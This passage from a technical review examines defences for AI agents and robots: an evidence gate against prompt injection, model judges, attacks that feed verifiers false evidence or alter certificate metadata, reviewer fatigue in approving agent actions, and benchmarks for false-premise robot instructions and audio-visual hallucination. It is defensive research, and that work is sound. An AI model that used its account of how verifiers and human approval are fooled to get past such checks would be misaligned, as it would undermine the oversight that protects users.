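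The undefended agent carried out every unsafe action in the replay, probably because of how the replay assigns its scores. A real agent running GPT-5.4 would be unlikely to do the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.8% and 97.8% on two tests of resistance to known prompt injections, although those tests came from the same data as its training. In a separate simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an undefended agent allowed 47.3% of attacks.

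The researchers also counted 1,103 unsupported action-critical claims across 500 of the tasks. The undefended agent acted on all of them, the agent with a warning in its prompt acted on 547 (49.6%), and the agent with the gate acted on none.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the labels marking claims as supported or unsupported came from the certificates' metadata, which the gate also uses. MARCUS's mirage rate has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label 150 of the claims from their text alone. It agreed with the original labels 95.3% of the time on whether a claim was action-critical, but only 33.3% of the time on whether it had support, which is no better than random guessing among the three possible labels. They take this as a sign that nobody can judge support from an agent's words. That is plausible, but it also leaves the labels without independent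 confirmation.

### Asking another model to judge the action

A simpler design would have a second model decide whether each proposed action is safe. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of such a judge, all using GPT-5.4:

| Judge | Unsafe actions allowed | Legitimate tasks completed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety instructions | 99.3% | 84.9% | 3.0 s |
| With the schema's predicates | 91.0% | about 85% | 4.0 s |
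| With a written verdict on each predicate | 85.5% | 85.7% | 4.4 s |
| Majority vote of five answers | 87.6% | 100% | 42.9 s |
| With a second round to reconsider | 79.3% | 71.4% | 15.1 s |

They conclude that a model cannot reliably tell trusted from untrusted content when both are in its prompt. The first row suggests that the test also has a problem. The judge in that row blocked 15% of the legitimate actions but less than 1% of the unsafe ones, whereas random blocking would stop equal shares of both.

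The scoring is one possible explanation. If GPT-5.4 ignored an injected command and proposed a harmless action, a judge would be right to approve it, but the test might still count the approval as a failure because the task is listed as unsafe. The undefended agent's 100% rate is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The figures for legitimate tasks are also unreliable because the sample appears to be very small. The percentages in the last three rows are consistent with 193 unsafe tasks and only seven legitimate ones, so 71.4% would be five out of seven.

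Other results for model judges are much better. With a prompt modelled on Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, GPT-5.4 stopped all 40 unsafe actions in a standard set. It let through 7 of 30 unsafe actions that the researchers designed to look trustworthy, while the evidence gate stopped all 30. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model that screens a coding agent's commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones (937 of 1,053).

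The text of those coding commands made the danger clear. A payment of 7,480 euros to a real supplier looks normal, and a judge can detect an error in the amount only if it has reliable evidence of the correct figure. Model judges are therefore probably much better at spotting suspicious actions than the 79 to 99% range suggests, but they are not a substitute for checking the invoice.

### Missing conditions and deceived verifiers

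The bound is useful only if its terms are small, and writing complete schemas is difficult. For 12 further tools, experts listed 50 predicates, and GPT-5.4 then drafted the schemas without help. It recovered 46% of the predicates under strict matching and 88% when conditions with a similar meaning also counted.

These recall figures understate the effect on the bound, because $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ is the probability that a schema lacks at least one necessary condition. Each tool has about four predicates. If the model misses each one independently, a schema is complete with probability $0.88^4$, or 60%, under lenient matching and $0.46^4$, or 4%, under strict matching. Even under lenient matching, $\delta_{\text{schema}}$ would be 40%, which would raise the bound for the misread invoice from 3.1% to 42.1%.

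Feedback from simulated attacks raised the lenient figure to 96%, and an expert's review, which took less than a minute per tool, raised it to 100%. The schemas then matched the experts' list, but the list itself may have been incomplete. A company would also have to repeat the work for each new tool.

Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers with attacks from 17 categories. In the first round, 15% of 1,500 attacks passed the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, which puts the upper limit on the pass rate at 0.22%. That limit treats the attacks as independent, but the attacks within each category were apparently near-copies, because an individual verifier either failed on all of them or on none. Counting each category as a single test raises the limit to $3.84/(17+3.84)$, or 18%. After the fixes, individual verifiers still accepted false evidence in 24% of the attacks, but the combined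 check stopped those attacks.

A separate test of the program that parses benchmark records found a more serious failure. None of 493 attacks on the content succeeded, but 428 of 600 did when the attacker could alter the structure of the metadata. The researchers point out that such an attacker would already have compromised the system around the agent. A company whose order database supplies the certificates therefore needs to protect the database as much as the gate.

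The gate becomes more restrictive when verifiers are missing rather than deceived. Without the text reader or the accessibility tree, it still blocked every unsafe action in a set of 600 tasks, but benign success fell to 66.7%.

In a simulation of 200 tasks, an attacker could adapt and retry up to five times, and no attack succeeded. However, Zhang and colleagues have not run full-scale trials in live environments, where an agent works through many web pages and each result affects the next step. They have not tested robots either. A robot about to pick up a cup has no page structure or accessibility tree to consult, so its verifiers would have to rely on cameras and other sensors.

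### Asking a person to confirm

Zhang and colleagues recommend that people keep confirming financial transfers, deletions, messages to outsiders and any use of passwords, even with the gate in place. Confirmation can fail if the agent doesn't ask or the person approves a mistake.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of relevant actions and all financial transactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deliberately difficult test of whether models seek approval. With a policy on when to do so, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The model still decides whether the policy applies, so it can fail to ask if it misunderstands the situation. A gate written in ordinary software can instead require confirmation for every payment.

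People are less reliable at spotting the mistake. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But the decline within sessions is consistent with other evidence of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval.

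Better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
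|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a software gate that tracks which data went into each file and ignores the agent's own account. It cut unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attempts for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another, but each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The agents worked with text tools, so the results support requiring outside evidence but don't test agents that read screenshots.

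A reviewer who reads only the agent's report can believe its hallucinations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. A new display later helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 36 people, who ran tests and inspected results but did not make the checks that would have exposed a hidden defect.

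A request reading "Pay 7,480 euros to this supplier?" therefore gives a person little chance of noticing the error. The request should show the amount in the bank's form beside an enlarged crop of the original invoice and the amount from the purchase order. If the gate lets through 3.1% of misread invoices and a person catches 13.6% of those, 2.7% of misread invoices still end in a wrong payment. If the person catches 75.8%, as reviewers did with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, that rate falls to 0.8%. Both estimates assume that people catch the errors the gate misses as often as they catch other errors. That assumption is optimistic if the same blurred digit misleads them too.

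## Robots given instructions the scene does not allow: Instruct-Verify-and-Act

A gate can check a payment because the agent's proposal names a button, an amount or an account, but a robot arm may receive only a stream of numbers for its motors. If someone asks a household robot for the red mug on the kitchen table and there is no such mug, the robot may reach for where a mug usually stands without stating that it sees one.

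### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction and usually the arm's recent positions, and produces the next movements:

$$\pi(o_t, l_t) \to A_{t:t+n-1},$$

where $o_t$ is the image at time $t$, $l_t$ is the instruction and $A$ contains the next $n$ actions. For an arm with seven joints, one action can be seven joint speeds and a value that opens or closes the gripper.

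Most defences for text and captions start from a sentence. CHAIR counts the objects a caption mentions, and Woodpecker turns a description into questions for a detector. An evidence gate, so far untested on robots, works only if the object an action concerns can be identified. A robot action written as eight numbers doesn't name an object, so these methods have no object to look up.

The errors are visible only in the robot's movement. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the model still closed the gripper where the bottle normally stood. The movement implies an unsupported claim that the bottle is there.

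*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour to the training data. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has finished the task, and some developers delete the moments when the arm stands still. The model is therefore never trained on an example in which it should wait.

A model may also make little use of the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary version. The picture alone was evidently enough to identify most of those tasks.

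In the simulated kitchen Jang and colleagues used, where ten tasks are possible, the instruction did determine which task the robot did, but not whether it moved. Two versions of GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's robot model, carried out the requested task in 92% and 96% of trials. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, the one version they tested this way still moved in all 200 trials and completed one of the ten tasks in 63.5% of them.

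### Teaching a robot to object

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh et al., 2025) introduces Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), which trains a VLA to answer in words when the scene does not allow an instruction. IVA builds on LLaRVA, which generates actions token by token, as a language model generates text, so its output can contain either a movement or a sentence.

The researchers took recorded movements for nine tasks in RLBench, a robot simulator, and rewrote some of the instructions so that they rested on a false premise. They used two kinds:

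- An in-domain false premise names a plausible object from a related task. In a scene with a jar to close, the instruction is to close the blue safe. The model should reply that it doesn't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar.
- An out-of-domain false premise is absurd, such as an instruction to open the top elephant in a scene with a drawer. The model should say that it can't find an elephant and end the interaction.

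The training set has 800 episodes per task. About 65% contain in-domain false premises and 20% contain out-of-domain ones. Within these episodes, a tenth of the steps have a false premise, so fewer than 9% of all training steps do. The visual and language encoders stay frozen, while low-rank adapters change the part of the model that generates the response. The model learns to predict each token of the correct response, whether that is a movement or a question.

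An object detector could check a reply such as "I don't see a safe". If IVA wrongly accepts an instruction, however, it outputs a movement, which is as hard to check as before.

### Results in nine simulated tasks

Hsieh and colleagues tested 25 episodes of each task, with the objects in new positions, and gave each episode one ordinary instruction and one with a false premise. They didn't use a physical robot. The only baseline was LLaRVA trained on ordinary instructions. The overall score is the average of success on ordinary and false-premise instructions.

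| Task | Ordinary success, LLaRVA | Ordinary success, IVA | Absurd requests detected by IVA | Overall, LLaRVA | Overall, IVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take meat off grill | 4% | 16% | 100% | 2% | 58% |
| Open drawer | 40% | 32% | 80% | 20% | 61% |
| Push buttons | 32% | 36% | 100% | 16% | 68% |
| Put money in safe | 40% | 28% | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Reach and drag | 44% | 60% | 100% | 22% | 80% |
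| Slide block | 88% | 92% | 100% | 44% | 96% |
| Sweep to dustpan | 60% | 88% | 100% | 30% | 94% |
| Turn tap | 40% | 32% | 80% | 20% | 61% |
| Close jar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 38.7% | 42.7% | 95.6% | 19.3% | 70.2% |

IVA also detected every in-domain false premise, while LLaRVA detected no false premises of either kind. The paper reports a 97.78% detection rate for absurd requests, but that figure is the average over both kinds.

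Detecting false premises accounts for 48.9 points of IVA's 50.9-point gain in the overall score, because LLaRVA scored zero on detection. Ordinary tasks account for the other 2.0. A program that recognised every false premise but couldn't move the arm would score 50% on every task, which is more than LLaRVA scored on any of them. IVA scored 50% this way on the jar task, where it recognised every false premise but never closed the jar.

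LLaRVA's scores of zero show only that a model doesn't refuse instructions if it hasn't been trained to. A stronger baseline would use an object detector to list what is in the scene and reject any instruction that names an object not on the list, much as a program can check for "Export" in a list of screen elements.

On ordinary instructions, the difference between success rates of 42.7% and 38.7% is well within the margin of error, so the training probably did little harm. But both models fail more than half the time, and the table doesn't separate failed movements from wrongful refusals. If a robot refused one feasible request in ten, those refusals could be hard to spot among so many failures.

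IVA may also have achieved its perfect in-domain score without checking whether the requested object was present. It trained on the same nine tasks, so it could have learned that the word "safe" doesn't belong with the jar scene. Testing it on a scene containing both a jar and a safe would show whether it detects the safe.

### Prompts, a motion check and training to hold still

Later research on other VLAs makes that explanation more plausible. Jang and colleagues trained GR00T N1.7 to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or a random string. Across three training runs, the robot completed no task in 1,800 trials with such inputs, although the arm often drifted. When the instruction named an absent object, the robot still moved every time and completed a task in 66–70% of trials, about as often as without the training. It had learned to recognise meaningless instructions, but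 not well-formed ones that don't fit the scene. IVA's training does include such well-formed instructions, but only for nine kinds of scene.

Jang and colleagues also tried a check like the one in MARCUS, except that it removes the instruction and keeps the image. Before the robot moves, the program computes its first movements twice, once with the instruction and once with an empty string. If the two are nearly the same, the instruction hasn't influenced the movement, and the arm stays still. The researchers set the cut-off so that 95% of the differences caused by random noise alone fall below it.

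For five of the six model versions tested, this check stopped at least 96% of the movements that followed empty, vague or nonsense instructions, and wrongly stopped at most 5% of those that followed ordinary instructions. For the sixth, π0.5, it wrongly stopped 22% of the movements that followed ordinary instructions. The check can't determine whether a task is possible, because a request for a missing mug may change the movement as much as a request for one that is present.

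Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six and cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested a longer warning on eight VLAs, also in simulation. It told the model to check the premises of the task and not to act if they were false. With the warning, OpenVLA completed the original task despite an impossible instruction 5.4 percentage points less often, but its success on valid instructions fell by 20.2 points. For π0-FAST, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. The warning seems to have disrupted these models generally instead of making them reject only the impossible instructions.

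Hou and colleagues also show why a failed task is poor evidence of a refusal. They paired each impossible instruction with a valid one in the same scene and measured how far the gripper approached the original target:

$$\text{approach ratio} = \frac{\text{distance closed with the impossible instruction}}{\text{distance closed with the valid instruction}},$$

capped at 1. If the gripper normally gets 40 cm closer to a bowl and still gets 30 cm closer after the instruction has become impossible, the ratio is 0.75. Among runs where the robot managed the valid task but not the original task under the impossible instruction, the average ratio was between 0.59 and 0.74, depending on the model. The robots often set off for the object and then failed to grasp it. A benchmark that counted every unfinished impossible task as a correct refusal would reward clumsiness.

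### HEAL: goals that do not match the scene

Some robots use a language model as a planner. The model writes a goal, such as "book inside carton", and other software works out the movements. The goal is a statement, so a checker can apply the methods used for text.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as planners on 2,574 prompts based on two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In the main experiment, the models received each scene as a text list of objects with their current and possible states. The results therefore measure how models handle a conflict between a task and a correct scene description, with no vision errors involved.

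The researchers created the conflicts in four ways. They added an absent object to the task, removed a necessary object from the scene, replaced object names with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. These are the shares of mentioned objects that weren't in the VirtualHome scene:

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Absent object added to task | Necessary object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
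|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |

The paper's main claim is that its prompts raise hallucination rates by up to 40 times, though its table shows a 72-fold rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These ratios depend heavily on the starting rate: GPT-4o's rate rose about 37-fold and Llama-3-8B's only tenfold, yet Llama's final rate was slightly higher. The synonym column also counts "bucket" as an error when the list uses "pail". That mismatch can break a planner that needs exact names, but it isn't an error about what the scene contains.

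Chakraborty and colleagues then asked three of the smaller models to revise their goals. One remedy gave general feedback, and the other, adapted from Woodpecker, named the objects that weren't there. In unrelated scenes, the models had originally mentioned 66–71% of the missing objects they were tested on. General feedback reduced this only to 55–61%. When told which objects were missing, the models still included 25–42% of them. Even this result is optimistic, because a working robot would first have to find out which objects were missing.

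A plan can avoid absent objects and still not make sense. One model, told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, turned on the shower. Another correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up, then chose to pick up some clothes. Neither goal would count as an error under CHAIR, because the shower and the clothes were in the scene. IVA offers an alternative as a question, which is safer as long as the robot waits for the answer, but Hsieh and colleagues haven't extended it to multi-turn conversations.

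A small additional test did use images, and it added objects to the task that were not in the scene. Qwen-VL-7B mentioned 31.8% of those objects when it saw the scene as an image, 30.3% when it had the text list and 24.4% when it had both. Two other models also did worst with the image alone and best with both. Even with both, all three planners still put many absent objects into their goals.

### Planners that look at photographs

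In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with images, pairing 1,250 photographs from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a planner should decline or query. Some instructions named missing objects, while others were ambiguous, contradictory or physically impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, abstaining on 39.0%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner made for robots, abstained on 16.5%.

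On average, the six models abstained most often when the requested object was missing (41.3%) and least often when it was ambiguous (2.6%). When asked for "the wooden block" in a scene with several, the models picked one. That would be harmless in many household tasks, so the 2.6% rate is less alarming than the rate for missing objects.

GPT-5.4 abstained less when set to reason for longer. Similarly, in HEAL, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented about twice as large a share of objects in unrelated scenes with thinking as without. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model find a workaround.

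On 1,000 of the instructions, a prompt that permitted abstention and gave examples raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Planners evidently respond to warnings far better than VLAs do. But every instruction in the set calls for abstention, so without the success rate on feasible instructions, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from recognising infeasible instructions and how much from abstaining more often in general.

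A single photograph may also be too little evidence that an object is absent. A mug that isn't on the table may be in the next room, just as a missing "Export" button may be in a menu. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, therefore has agents explore before they report a target as not found.

### KnowNo: when to ask for help

A robot that is unsure can ask a person, but it needs a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues proposed one, KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). It is based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

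A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes several next steps. The program adds "an option not listed here", labels the options with letters and asks the model to choose. The probability the model assigns to each letter is its confidence $f(y)$ in that option. The robot keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

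The threshold comes from $N$ example scenarios with known correct answers. Each gets a score $\kappa_i = 1 - f(y_i)$, which is high when the model had little confidence in the correct option $y_i$. For an accepted error rate $\epsilon$, the program sorts the scores and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, called $\hat q$. The robot then keeps the options

$$C = \{\,y : f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}, \qquad P(\text{correct option} \in C) \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

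With 400 examples and an accepted error rate of 15%, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. A new scenario's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions among the old scores, so the chance that it is at most $\hat q$ is at least 341/401, or about 85%.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.78, so the threshold is 0.22. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and only the plastic one is microwave-safe.

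| Candidate action | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put in the plastic bowl | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Put in the metal bowl | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| An option not listed | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Options kept | Two | One |
| Robot's response | Asks which bowl | Acts |

The 85% guarantee is an average over scenarios like the examples, so it doesn't apply to each individual request. It holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, though the robot will ask questions more often if the model is poor. It also depends on people answering correctly, the arm being able to carry out the plan, and the text describing the objects correctly.

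Unlike IVA, KnowNo has been tested on physical robots, and the trials show how the second of these assumptions affects the results. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, a mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it completed 51% of the tasks. In a second experiment, an arm sorted toy food over several steps. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, close to the target of 75%, but needed help at some point in 92% of them.

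### When the robot misperceives the scene

The rule can fail when the description is wrong. If the object detector overlooks the plastic bowl and labels the metal one "plastic", the language model receives a description of a single plastic bowl. It may then give that option a confidence of 0.95, which is reasonable given the text, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

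Suppose the detector describes the important objects correctly in 90% of kitchens and the 85% guarantee holds in those kitchens. If the robot fails in all the others, its guaranteed success rate across all kitchens is $0.90 \times 0.85 = 76.5\%$.

In principle, developers can include these errors in the calibration by running the real detector on each example and labelling the correct action from the actual scene. The misdescribed kitchens would then produce high scores, $\hat q$ would rise, and the robot would keep more options and ask more often. If more than 15% of the examples contained an error that left the correct option with almost no confidence, the confidence threshold for keeping an option would fall close to zero and the robot would ask nearly every time. A person choosing from the list would also need to see the real counter, because the list may describe the metal bowl as plastic.

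Ren and colleagues left perception errors to future work. *CPNav* (November 2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that use a vision-language model to search unfamiliar places for an object. Conformal prediction suits such models because it needs only calibration examples and no access to the models' weights. The examples have to resemble the places where the robot will work, and the robot's camera and model have to get objects wrong about as often in the examples as they do in those places.

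## Sounds inferred from pictures and pictures inferred from sounds: AVHBench

With a microphone, a robot can detect things its camera misses, such as an alarm in the next room. But audio also gives a model more to draw wrong conclusions from. The model may wrongly report barking because a video shows a dog, or wrongly report a dog in the picture because the soundtrack contains barking. Researchers call such errors cross-modal hallucinations. *AVHBench*, by Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind the attention method), tests for them in both directions.

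### Silent objects and unseen sounds

AVHBench has four tasks:

| Task | Example | When the right answer is "no" | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound suggested by the picture | "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" | The dog is visible but silent | 2,290 questions |
| Object suggested by the sound | "Is the dog visible in the video?" | The dog is audible but out of view | 1,136 questions |
| Matching | Do the sound and the picture belong together? | The sound comes from another video | 1,876 questions |
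| Captioning | "Describe what you see and hear" | – | 1,106 captions |

The questions add up to 5,302, although the paper's introduction gives 5,816. Half of the correct answers are "yes".

The 2,136 videos come from two existing collections. In 1,030 of them, the researchers replaced the soundtrack with one from another video. An image tagger listed what was visible, and GPT-4 used these tags and the existing captions to sort objects into visible and sounding, visible but silent, and audible but out of view. People corrected the lists, and a program turned them into questions. Three annotators then checked the answers and corrected about 20% of them, so the automatic labels alone would have made a poor test.

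Each question in the first two tasks is about one input, but the object it names is always present in the other. A model that answers from the wrong input will therefore say "yes" every time and score 50%.

### Accuracy with one input and with two

Kim and colleagues first tested six models, and most scored near or below chance. They later added three newer models. They then repeated the first two tasks, providing only the input that the question was about.

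| Model | Sound questions, both inputs | Sound questions, sound only | Picture questions, both inputs | Picture questions, picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA | 50.2% | 58.4% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| PandaGPT | 61.3% | 64.1% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| Video-SALMONN | 65.2% | 66.5% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 74.2% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini-Flash | 63.0% | 65.2% | 83.3% | 84.3% |

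Accuracy was nearly always higher with one input than with both. Video-LLaMA's results on picture questions are an exception, because it answered "yes" almost every time with or without the sound. POPE found the same bias towards "yes" in early image models. Gemini-Flash's last figure can't be right as printed. AVHBench reports that the model answered "yes" to 31.4% of those questions, and since "yes" was correct for half of them, its accuracy could be at most 81.4%.

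The benchmark is also designed to make the second input misleading, whereas in ordinary videos it often helps. In *CAD*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 800 questions from another benchmark, CMM. Given both sound and picture, the model answered wrongly on 4.5% of the questions it had got right with each alone, and correctly on 8.7% of those it had got wrong with each alone. These percentages are of different sets of questions, so they don't show that combining the inputs helps more often than it harms.

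Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, found the opposite effect on AVHBench's picture questions, where adding the sound raised accuracy from 61.5% to 77.2%. Their main model was also Video-LLaMA2, so the contradiction may come from how each team removed the sound. The two studies agree on sound questions, where Baid, Xue and Grauman found that giving the model more video frames lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 74.0%.

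### A boat and an invented splash

*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model inferring sounds from pictures. A video shows a man standing in front of a boat, and the model reports the man's voice and the occasional splash of a jumping fish, although the recording contains neither. Antipov (2026) described this effect in an August 2026 Russian news article based on the research, *Нейросеть смотрит на лодку — и слышит плеск воды, которого нет* ("A neural network looks at a boat and hears splashing that isn't there").

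A simple calculation shows how the picture can cause this. Suppose that boats in the training videos came with splashing nine times as often as without it, and that a silent recording is 50 times as likely without splashing as with it. The odds of splashing are then

$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{w},$$

where $w$ is the weight the model gives to the sound. With full weight, $w = 1$, the odds are 0.18 and the probability is 15%. With $w = 0.3$, the odds are 2.8 and the probability is 74%, so the model reports a splash. If the same model had no picture and started from even odds, the probability would be only 24%. The picture therefore adds an error because the model gives too little weight to the silence.

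Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, found signs of such underweighting inside Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They used 500 videos, half of them with a swapped soundtrack, and had a language model score how faithfully Qwen's descriptions reported the sounds. The score was 60% for ordinary videos and 23% for swapped ones. But when they translated Qwen's internal audio vectors into words, those words covered 61.4% of what was audible. This test is easier because wrong extra words aren't penalised, but the result suggests that Qwen encoded many sounds it left out of its descriptions.

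The loss happened mostly in the late layers. When the researchers blocked the answer from using the visual tokens in those layers, the model recovered much of its accuracy about sounds in the swapped videos. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) describes the same visual bias in first-person video, which is close to what a robot's camera records.

### Weighting each input by the question

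Blocking the picture helps only if a program knows that the question is about sound. MAD, short for modality-adaptive decoding, leaves that decision to the model and needs no training:

1. The program asks the model whether the question needs audio, video or both. The probabilities of the three replies become the weights $w_a$, $w_v$ and $w_{av}$, which add up to 1.
2. For each new word, the model computes scores with both inputs ($z_{AV}$), with the sound only ($z_A$), with the picture only ($z_V$) and with neither ($z_0$).
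3. The program combines the scores, with $\gamma = 2.5$:

$$z = (2+2\gamma w_{av})z_{AV} + \big(1+\gamma(w_a-w_{av})\big)z_A + \big(1+\gamma(w_v-w_{av})\big)z_V - \gamma(w_a+w_v)z_0 .$$

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a splash. The lead of "yes" over "no" is 1.0 with both sound and picture, −2.0 with sound only, 2.0 with picture only and 0.5 with neither. If the model gives the sound-only reply a weight of 0.8 and each of the other three a weight of 0.1, the combined lead is −2.1 and the answer is "no".

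If it instead assigns 0.8 to "both", the lead is 5.8 and the answer is "yes". The factor for the sound-only score becomes −0.75, so the silence on the recording counts in favour of a splash. This could easily happen when a user asks for a description of everything in a video. MAD's description did leave out the splash in the boat example, but that is only one case.

On AVHBench, MAD raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.6% and Video-LLaMA2's from 77.4% to 79.4%. On CMM, the gains were about eight points. Simply extending visual contrastive decoding to sound lowered the two models' AVHBench scores to 73.7% and 70.4%, so this defence for still images does not carry over to audio-visual input unless it accounts for which input matters.

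Deng and colleagues' method, conflict-aware decoding (CAD), builds on MAD. If the sound alone and the picture alone both lead to a confident "no" but the combination leads to "yes", CAD shifts weight from the combined score to the separate ones. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 76.1% without a defence, 81.2% with MAD and 84.1% with CAD. CAD calculates the conflict from a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", which an agent doesn't have when it writes a free description or fills in a tool call.

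An agent could use a simpler version of the comparison MARCUS makes with and without an input. Before acting on a reported splash, it could ask about the sound again with the picture removed. This would catch a sound inferred from the picture, but not one misheard in the recording.

### Training with new questions and swapped soundtracks

Kim and colleagues' own remedy is to train Video-LLaMA further, in two parts. The first uses captioned recordings to improve the small network that connects the audio encoder to the language model. The second trains low-rank adapters on 87,624 questions about 10,327 other videos. The same automatic procedure produced these questions, without human checks. AVinstruct, in the last column, is a separate multiple-choice test.

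| Training | Sound questions | Picture questions | Matching | AVinstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| Audio connection | 58.1% | 52.8% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| New questions | 76.6% | 79.1% | 50.8% | 44.2% |
| Both | 77.3% | 83.9% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

The new questions produce most of the gain on AVHBench but hardly any on AVinstruct when used alone, so the model may partly have learned AVHBench's style of question. The better audio connection helps little on AVHBench and a good deal on AVinstruct. Even with both changes, the model can barely detect whether a soundtrack belongs to its video.

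Baid and colleagues adapt preference training, which carries over from still images if the preference pairs isolate the sound. They give a video the soundtrack of another clip and train the model to prefer a description of what is audible over one of what is visible. They also train it to assign a lower probability to a caption when the sound that supported it is removed. After training on 5,000 pairs, Video-LLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions rose from 74.0% to 79.9%. Its precision rose from 68.6% to 78.2%, but its recall fell from 88.5% to 82.8%, so it confirmed fewer invented sounds but missed more real ones. That could be a bad trade for an agent that listens for a smoke alarm. The trained model also failed to report a brief clink of coins.

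Comparing such gains across papers is risky. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 73.0% on the sound questions in Chung and colleagues' tests, 75.7% in Deng and colleagues' and 66.7% in Baid and colleagues', which may have used a different size of the model. These starting scores differ by more than most of the improvements. The tests also all end with an answer or a caption, so none measures whether a model that invents fewer sounds takes fewer wrong actions.

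### Events that fall between frames

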